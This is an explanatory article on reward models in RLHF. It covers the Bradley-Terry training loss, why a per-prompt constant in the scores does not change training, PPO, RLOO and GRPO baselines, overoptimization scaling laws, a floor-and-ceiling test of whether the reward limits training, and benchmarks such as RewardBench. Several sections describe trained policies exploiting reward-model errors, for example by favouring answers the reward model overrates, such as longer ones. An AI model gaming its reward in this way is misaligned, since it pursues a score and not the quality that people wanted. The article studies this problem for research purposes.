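# Reward models as the bottleneck in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how their variance affects the trained policy

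## How a reward model trains a policy, and what its variance can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and training shifts that distribution.

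The policy learns from the reward model's scores, not directly from human judgements. An error in the scores can therefore become an error in the policy's behaviour, and the policy learns little when good and bad answers get nearly the same score. The reward model may therefore be the bottleneck in RLHF. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, accept that RLHF depends heavily on the reward model's quality and ask how to measure it. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are.

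"Variance" can mean a spread of scores that training needs, or disagreement between reward models that is mostly noise. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the scores are produced and how the training algorithm uses them.

### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic three-step recipe, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. First, hired labelers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (supervised fine-tuning). Next, labelers ranked four to nine model answers for each of another 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the developers trained a reward model on those pairs. Finally, the developers trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts that had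 no human labels.

Training recipes have become more elaborate since then. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how DeepSeek R1's developers ran most of their reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then added preference-trained reward models in the last stage, alongside more reasoning problems. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialists and then distil them into one model. Learned reward models still matter for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is helpful.

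A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer added to turn its final internal state into one number, $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training it requires a rule that links scores to human choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred, while the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2.

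Training then picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr].$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points below. The rule allows for honest disagreement among labelers, which is necessary because InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

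Only a difference of two scores appears in the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, spell out the consequence. Take any reward model $r$ and define $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+C(x)$, where $C(x)$ may be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Then

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1)+C(x)-r(x,y_2)-C(x) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

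and the two models have exactly the same loss on any set of comparisons. Preference data contain no evidence about whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a correct sum, because no labeler ever compared the two. The level of a prompt's scores is therefore a by-product of the network and its training. The size of a gap is a different matter. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, and the loss would register the change.

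### From scores to a trained policy

The last step looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns high scores without straying far from the policy it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\bigl(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

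The penalty is used because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those the labelers compared. If training pushes the policy far enough beyond them, it leads to overoptimization, where a higher score no longer means a better answer. The penalty slows overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty doesn't directly address the reward model's errors, and that it also holds the policy back where moving away would be an improvement.

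In principle the objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $C(x)$ to every score multiplies each term by $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor, so the constant cancels a second time. Two reward models that differ only by $C(x)$ share the same best policy. (Their own method, DPO, uses this formula to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

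Computing $Z(x)$ for a language model is infeasible because it sums over every possible answer. RLHF algorithms instead sample a few answers, score them, and compute each one's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline representing the policy's expected reward on that prompt. They then make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in steps scaled by the size of the advantage. Lambert gives the formulas for the three common algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline.

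- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token, uses the gap between outcome and prediction as the advantage, and clips the update so that a single batch cannot move the policy far.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts from each score the mean score of the others.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

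A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-n, the system samples $n$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The distribution of returned answers has a KL divergence from the policy of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 0.64 for $n=4$. Best-of-n depends only on which answer scores highest, so neither $C(x)$ nor the size of the gaps between scores affects it.

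### Four things that vary

**Reward variance** is the variance of one reward model's scores over the answers that one policy gives to one prompt. Razin and colleagues show that it equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores answers the policy is likely to produce. Training depends on these differences, because every advantage is zero if every answer gets the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow, however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

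Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the policy gives each answer a quarter of the time, the reward variance is 1.25. If it gives the top answer 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the variance is 0.14, although the scores are the same.

**Seed disagreement** is the difference between the scores that several reward models give to the same answer when the models were trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed controls such things as the order of the data and the initial values of new parameters. People's preferences do not change between runs, so the disagreement reflects what the data did not determine. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons can still give different scores to the answers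 that matter in training.

**Differences between prompts and tasks** can affect both the level and the spread of a reward model's scores. Its scores might run from 3 to 6 for recipe requests and from −0.2 to 0.1 for algebra. Pooling them gives a wide distribution, mostly because of the gap between the two tasks. Multiplying a prompt's scores by $c$ multiplies its reward variance by $c^2$, so shrinking scores to a tenth of their size leaves a hundredth of the variance. Razin and colleagues therefore normalize the scores before comparing variance between reward models.

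**Variation between trained policies** is the kind a user would notice, since policies trained against different reward models may answer the same question differently. It is only loosely linked to seed disagreement, because some disagreement has no effect on the trained policy and some reverses its preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues come close to observing this variation when they follow a summarization policy through training. They find that reward models agree less and less about how to rank its answers, and conclude that the policy has become closely fitted to the one reward model used to train it.

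### Three training runs, four answers

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Three training runs that differ only in their seed produce three reward models, and each model scores the same four answers, A to D, to one prompt. The policy gives each answer a quarter of the time. The variances below are calculated by dividing by the number of scores, and "centred" means after subtracting each run's mean.

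| Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Variance across runs, raw | Variance across runs, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.22 | 0.89 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| D | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Reward variance | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | | |

Each run has a reward variance of 1.25, so by that measure the three reward models are equally good for training a policy. The measure does not capture how they disagree.

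The raw scores vary across runs for every answer, and most for A. Averaged over the four answers, this variance is 2.44, of which 2.00 comes from differences in the runs' mean scores. Those differences don't affect how the answers compare. Run 2, for example, is run 1 with 3 added to every score, a shift that leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. After centring, the only remaining variance is 0.89 each for A and C, because run 3 swaps their scores.

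Only that remainder matters, because it changes how the responses are ranked. Run 1 implies that a person would prefer A to C 88% of the time, and run 3 implies 12%. The swap also reverses the order of A and B and of B and C, so if run 1 has the true order, run 3 ranks only three of the six pairs correctly.

With $\beta=1$, the exact solution for runs 1 and 2 is a policy that gives A 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. For run 3, it is a policy that gives C 64% of the time and A 9%. If run 1's scores are the gold reward, the measure an experiment treats as the truth, the untrained policy earns 0.5 on average. Training against run 1 or run 2 raises this to 1.49. Training against run 3 lowers it to 0.38, even though run 3's own scores for the policy rise to 1.49. The training reward alone would therefore show the same improvement in all three cases.

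### Noise in the gradient

In reinforcement learning, "variance" has an older and more common meaning, the variance of gradient estimates. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with theirs. The gradient, the direction in which training should move the policy, is an average over all possible answers. An algorithm estimates it from a few sampled answers, so the estimate varies from sample to sample. The variance of gradient estimates measures this sampling noise, which exists even with a single, perfect reward model.

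Suppose the policy in the example has one adjustable number per answer, the softmax function turns the four numbers into probabilities, and the gradient for A's number is estimated from one sampled answer. Without a baseline, the estimate averages 0.375 in both runs, but its variance is 0.45 in run 1 and 3.83 in run 2. So the constant, which changes neither the loss nor the best policy, makes the variance of the gradient estimate more than eight times as large, while the reward variance stays at 1.25.

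Subtracting a baseline, here the mean score of the policy's answers, fixes this and reduces the noise to 0.22 for both runs. The average estimate doesn't change because, as Lambert shows, any quantity that depends only on the prompt contributes zero to the expected gradient. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for RLOO's leave-one-out baseline because it is recomputed at every step from the current policy's other answers, needs no extra network, and leaves the estimate unbiased, though it requires more sampling. Rafailov and colleagues attribute some of PPO's instability to the same source, since its value function has to learn a prompt-dependent level that can be hard to learn and doesn't affect the best policy.

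### What the scores must do to be usable

A reward model's scores must separate the answers that the policy actually gives. A reward model that scores an expert's essay far above gibberish may still give nearly equal scores to four competent drafts from the same policy, and it will have to score those drafts during training.

They must also rank those answers correctly. Run 3 spreads the answers exactly as widely as run 1, but it drives the policy the wrong way. RLOO would learn almost nothing from a reward model that ranked the answers perfectly but separated them by only a thousandth of a point. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge those gaps and any error in them equally.

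How much scores need to be comparable across prompts depends on the algorithm. RLOO and GRPO subtract a mean within each prompt, so $C(x)$ drops out of their advantages, though under RLOO a prompt with widely spread scores still changes the policy more than one with compressed scores. An algorithm that uses one baseline for a whole batch would treat every answer to a high-scoring prompt as a success, including the bad ones. Early adjustments to the scores did not fix this. InstructGPT's developers shifted all scores by the same amount so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set the overall mean to 0 and the overall variance to 1. Both adjustments apply to all prompts together, so differences between prompts remain.

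Finally, the scores should indicate where they are unreliable, which a single score per answer cannot do. Run 1 gives A a 2, and nothing in that score shows that another seed would have ranked A third. Comparing the three runs does show this, but only after the constants are removed. In the raw scores, B looks less certain than C because its variance is higher (2.00 against 1.56), yet B's scores are identical across runs once the constants are removed. Even agreement between runs is limited evidence, because reward models trained on the same data can share a mistake, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. All three runs rank D last, and if D were in fact the best answer, the twelve scores would not reveal the error.

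## Testing whether the reward model is what limits training

A developer whose trained policy disappoints could work on the reward model, the prompts, the policy's size or the optimizer. Calling the reward model the bottleneck means that work on it would improve the policy most. The general argument for this is plausible, but it is not enough to show that the claim is true in a particular case, so the developer has to test it.

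### The bottleneck argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The policy sees people's preferences only through the score.
2. The reward model learns those preferences from far less data than the language model learned language from. InstructGPT's reward model had comparisons on 33,000 prompts, while a language model's pretraining text runs to billions of words.
3. Training moves the policy's answers towards places where the score is wrong. An optimizer raises the score by any route open to it, and one route is to give answers that the reward model overrates.

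Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a mild version of this selection effect. Suppose an answer's score $s$ is its gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Among answers with score $s$, the average gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

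Both variances are measured across answers. If the error has half the variance of the gold reward, answers that score 3 have an average gold reward of 2, because selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. Higher-scoring answers still have higher gold rewards on average, so in this version optimization never does harm. Harm requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparison data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

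The premises imply that a policy trained on an imperfect score will generally be worse than its score suggests, and that further training may at some point make it worse. But a given run may not have reached that point, because a weak optimizer, a small policy or badly chosen prompts could stop progress long before the reward model's errors matter.

The premise about data is also weaker than it seems, because a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, which already contains a good deal of information about what makes a proof valid or a paragraph clear. The comparisons only have to show which of those qualities people value. And an error in the reward model doesn't affect training if the policy never gives the answers that the model scores wrongly.

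### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the shortfall carefully. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

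With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gold reward set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient in the RLHF objective). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how soon errors outweigh the gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives best-of-n a peak gold reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the peak. For PPO, the peak gold reward is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

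Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it on data up to $n=60{,}000$, well beyond the range they had used to choose it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which means a later and higher peak. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models barely beat chance, and training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one.

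A KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Their formula also predicts that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh labels for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant from round to round, which they did not test.

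These curves are now four years old, and the experiment used a reward model as its gold reward, a limitation that larger models would not remove. The curves show how much a small model's errors can distort a policy, but they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the PPO formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula still fitted well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model. At least part of the limit comes from learning preferences from a finite set of comparisons, whichever model learns them.

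The other change concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

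where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The proof rests on a fact about normal distributions: the best of $N$ draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean on average. A KL budget of $K$ allows about as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, which gives the term in $K$. As for the data, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The policy knows nothing about any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best relevant one among those $2M$.

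The smaller term is the limit. If $K$ is roughly below $\log(pM)$, the policy has not moved far enough to use the information in the comparisons, and collecting more would not help. If $K$ is above it, the data are the limit, and further optimization could do harm. Extra data also help less as the dataset grows. With $p=1$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by about 10%.

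Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results support steeply diminishing returns much more strongly than they support this exact formula. The researchers used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the exact solution to the RLHF objective. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

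### Evidence from people and from relabelled data

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a setup closer to ordinary practice. They built ten policies and ten reward models from LLaMA2-7B, varying the amount of training data to produce models of different quality. They then ran RLHF on every pairing, using questions from Stack Exchange, and had GPT-4 grade the resulting answers from 1 to 10. Improving either the policy or the reward model gave better results up to a threshold, after which further improvement made no difference.

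Saturation like this could have several causes, so Lu and colleagues checked the reward model and the policy separately. The reward model still ranked answers well on held-out pairs from each of their datasets, and the policy still answered well on the prompts used for reinforcement learning. They then collected an answer from each of two policies to 1,000 of those prompts and asked people which they preferred. The best reward model's ranking differed from the human choice 35% of the time according to the abstract, or about 40% according to the results section.

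Random scores would disagree half the time. Even a perfect reward model would disagree sometimes, because people disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's labelers did on about 27% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the answers and annotators were different, but it suggests that much of the 35% may be disagreement that no reward model could remove.

A follow-up experiment is better evidence that the problem was the reward. When Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, RLHF with the same two models gave significantly better results. They then automated the filter by estimating, for each prompt, how likely the policy is to give answers that the reward model overrates. Dropping the worst 20% of prompts improved performance by 4.5%, while dropping a random 20% did not help. These results are less certain because GPT-4 wrote the bad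 answers for the most successful version of the filter and also graded the outcome.

The labels may also be wrong. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, examined HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better, and counted a verdict when at least three of the four judgments matched. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 51,714 (68%) of the roughly 76,000 training pairs and disagreed on 20,938 (27%). The rest were ties, duplicates, empty answers or pairs whose preferred answer was toxic.

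GPT-4 disagreed with the labels about as often as InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another, so the 27% should not be read as an error rate. The prompt also told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, although HH-RLHF keeps separate subsets for the two, and its template always listed the originally preferred answer first, which could bias a judge that is sensitive to order. The count does show that many labels in this dataset depend on who is judging.

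Liu and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. People then compared the trained policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the cleaned mixed test set | Trained policy wins | Trained policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 8% |
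| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models gave better policies, as the bottleneck claim predicts, but the gains in win rate were not proportional to the gains in accuracy. Ziya was 24 points more accurate than Beaver, and the policy trained with it won 7 points more often. Moving from Ziya to Pythia added only 2 points of accuracy but raised the win rate by 22 points. These reward models also differ in many other ways, including their training data.

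The result for Beaver is the most puzzling. It ranked the mixed test pairs slightly less accurately than chance, yet the policy trained on it won twice as often as it lost. Perhaps Alpaca-7B was already that good before PPO. The comparison omits the untrained policy and a policy trained on a meaningless reward, so it doesn't show how much any of the four reward models contributed.

### Evidence that other parts limit training

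In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied several parts of the process and found that no change improved results as reliably as increasing scale does in pretraining. They trained more than 20 models, with reward models and policies of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters, on a mixture of mathematics, code and general chat. Larger reward models brought modest gains in policy training. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four sampled answers per prompt, PPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3.

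On reasoning tasks, using the same reward models to choose among a policy's answers (best-of-$n$) improved accuracy considerably more than using their scores to train the policy with PPO. If a reward model can pick out better answers that PPO doesn't teach the policy to give, PPO isn't using all of the reward model's signal. The accuracy gap overstates how much signal is lost, because best-of-$n$ gets $n$ attempts at each test question and the trained policy gets one, so some gap would remain even with a perfect optimizer.

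Sampling more answers per prompt during training also helped, but most of the gain came from increasing the number from one to four. With 16 answers, the score on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, fell sharply.

Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gain less from RLHF when the reward model stays the same size. This finding is compatible with the reward model being the bottleneck, but doesn't establish it. A larger policy starts from a higher level and has less to gain. It may also give answers whose differences are too fine for the same reward model to judge, in which case the reward model does limit its gain. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern with two policy sizes. Their larger policy gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its reward model score and its gold reward was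 almost the same. This suggests that the larger policy gained less because it had less room to improve, more than because it was more prone to exploit the reward model.

The supply of good prompts may also limit training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for choosing new prompts for PPO. Raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained policy noticeably worse. The paper's explanation is that good training prompts are scarce, so choosing more prompts means including worse ones.

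Hou and colleagues name errors in the reward model and shortcomings in the optimizer as possible causes of the weak scaling, but do not claim to know which is responsible. In their runs, extra training prompts kept raising the reward but added little to benchmark performance, which points to the reward model. The comparison with best-of-n, however, points to the optimizer. Separating the two causes requires a run in which the reward has no errors.

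### A floor and a ceiling

A developer can get that run by training the same policy three times. The starting policy, prompts, optimizer, settings and number of steps stay fixed, and only the reward changes:

- a random reward, such as a coin flip for each answer, gives the floor;
- the learned reward is the one under test;
- the gold reward gives the ceiling.

The developer then evaluates all three policies with the gold reward, or with another measure that was not used to train the learned reward.

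Suppose the policies score 50, 58 and 62. Informative rewards can add 12 points in this setup, from 50 to 62, and the learned reward added 8 of them, or 67%. The developer could expect to gain the other 4 points by replacing the learned reward with a perfect one. Scoring above 62 would require changing something other than the reward.

If the scores were 50, 61 and 62 instead, improving the reward model would be of little use. If they were 50, 51 and 51, even training on the true reward would barely improve this policy, and the developer should look at the prompts or the optimizer.

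The random run is necessary because reinforcement learning can change a policy's score even when the reward carries no information. Suppose the untrained policy scores 47. A developer who used that score as the floor would credit the learned reward with 11 of 15 points, or 73%, even though 3 of those 11 points had nothing to do with the learned reward.

The share is also imprecise. If each of the three scores has an independent standard error of 1 point, the 67% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 46% to 87%. Detecting small differences between reward models therefore requires several runs with each.

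The share also depends on the optimizer. If a better optimizer lifts the gold run to 70 and leaves the learned run at 58, the learned reward captures 8 points of 20, or 40%, although the reward model is the same. The reward model now limits training more than it did before, so a developer who improves the optimizer should repeat the test. The gold run is also not a strict maximum, since Razin and colleagues showed that a learned reward can beat the gold reward early in training.

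The main practical difficulty is finding a gold reward. A mathematics problem with a known answer provides one, but for a letter of condolence the developer needs human judges or a much stronger model. If the developer uses a stronger model, the test measures distance from that model's ratings.

### The test applied to mathematics

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran a test of this kind on mathematics problems. They trained a policy, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, with a version of GRPO on 5,584 problems, sampling eight answers to each. The learned reward came from a 27-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. They compared it with the same base model used as an ordinary judge, reading its probability for each option. They also used rewards from the answer key as an upper bound and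 from a coin flip as a lower bound. They measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, and ran a further comparison using only the 1,758 training problems that the policy mostly failed.

| Reward used in training | MATH500, all training problems (100 steps) | MATH500, hard problems only (50 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | – |
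| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus credit for correct steps | – | 75.7% |

On the full set, informative rewards could add 4.1 points, and the calibrated judge captured 4.0 of them, or 98%. The 95% interval for the calibrated judge's result runs from 1.75 points below the answer key's to 1.5 points above it. If the 4.1 points are taken as exact, the true share could therefore be anywhere from 57% to more than 100%. The ordinary judge captured 66%, which is 1.3 points less than the calibrated judge, but that difference is small enough to be noise.

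The reward was therefore probably not the main limit for this policy on these problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor's data suggest that the main limit was the difficulty of the prompts. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all correct or all wrong because the prompt was too easy or too hard for the policy. The answer key gives every answer in such a group the same reward, so every advantage is zero, and a better judge could not have helped much either.

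The reward mattered more on the hard problems. There, training with the calibrated judge, which also gave partial credit for correct steps, raised accuracy by 1.9 points over the untrained policy, compared with 3.1 points for training with the answer key. (The untrained policy is the baseline because there was no random run.) The 1.2-point shortfall is not statistically significant, but Agnihotri and Kapoor think it is real because accuracy on the training problems also lagged.

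They explain that the judge was overconfident on hard problems, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 for the answer key. Because their version of GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, smaller gaps led to smaller updates.

The hard problems also show why a gold reward may not be the best possible reward for training. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the answer key gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A judge that credits correct steps can still score a nearly correct answer above a nonsensical one. Combining this credit with the answer-key reward gave the best score in the hard-problem comparison, 75.7%, though its lead over the answer key alone was well within the noise.

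The experiment has serious limits, most of which Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge. They ran each reward with one seed, on one small policy and in one subject. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy, and a large model may simply be good at grading a small one's answers. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge. They did not train the policy against a Bradley-Terry reward model, the usual kind, so the result shows that a learned reward can come close to the ground truth on checkable problems, but not that a Bradley-Terry model does.

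### Where checkable answers have replaced learned rewards

For problems whose answers a program can check, many developers no longer need a learned reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute much recent progress in reasoning to exact checkers, which compare a final answer in mathematics with the reference or run unit tests on code. They add that DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because such models were expensive and the policy could exploit them.

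Developers still use learned judgement where no checker exists, which Agnihotri and Kapoor say includes proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment. By their account, DeepSeek-V4 (2026) replaced the model that gives a single score with the policy itself, which writes out a judgement guided by a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Kimi K2 (2025) also judges its own answers, comparing them in pairs against rubrics. For Kimi K3 (2026), a judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no report from any of these models' developers on whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

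*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines verifiers for reasoning tasks with a generative reward model, partly to make the reward harder to exploit.

The claim that the reward model is the bottleneck therefore applies to fewer cases than it did in 2022. When a program can check the answer, training may not use a reward model at all, and a more likely limit is the supply of problems at the right difficulty. The program can still miss errors, since code may pass every test but fail on an untested case, and bad reasoning may lead to a correct final answer.

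For open-ended work, the claim still applies to whatever does the judging. Preferences still affect the policy only through the judge's verdicts, and training still favours answers that the judge overrates. Scarce data matters somewhat less, because a judge with a rubric relies mostly on what it learned in pretraining and needs fewer comparisons. A policy that judges itself may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

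## Choosing a reward model by its benchmark accuracy

When the reward model limits the results of RLHF, a developer needs a better one and can choose from many published models. Testing each in a full RLHF run would take too much compute, so developers usually compare the models' accuracy on a public benchmark. That accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling, but it predicts much less well how good a policy trained with that reward model will be.

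### How accuracy benchmarks are built and scored

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, which became the most widely used benchmark. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better answer and a worse one. The score is the share of pairs ranked correctly, so guessing earns 50%. The pairs fall into four categories:

- Chat has ordinary requests, mostly with a clear difference in quality between the answers.
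- Chat Hard has trick questions and bad answers that look good, such as a polished reply to a slightly different question.
- Safety has requests that a model should refuse, and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning pairs correct code or mathematics with flawed versions.

The overall score averages these four categories and a set of older preference tests, which counts half as much as each category, partly because its labels are noisier. An early leader, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four categories and 74.3 on the older tests, so its overall score was (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

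High scores on RewardBench don't always carry over to other benchmarks. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 93.8% on RewardBench but only 67.3% on RM-Bench, which draws on the same prompts but varies the style and length of the answers.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unused questions that people asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have already seen them. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model that scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time might get only 70% of these questions right, because it must do so for all three. Scores average about 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

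The benchmark covers six domains, which use different methods to decide which answer is right. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks the answer. For factual accuracy, two language models have to agree. The researchers checked every mathematics question by hand. The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Ties tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. The size of the gaps doesn't count in the other five domains.

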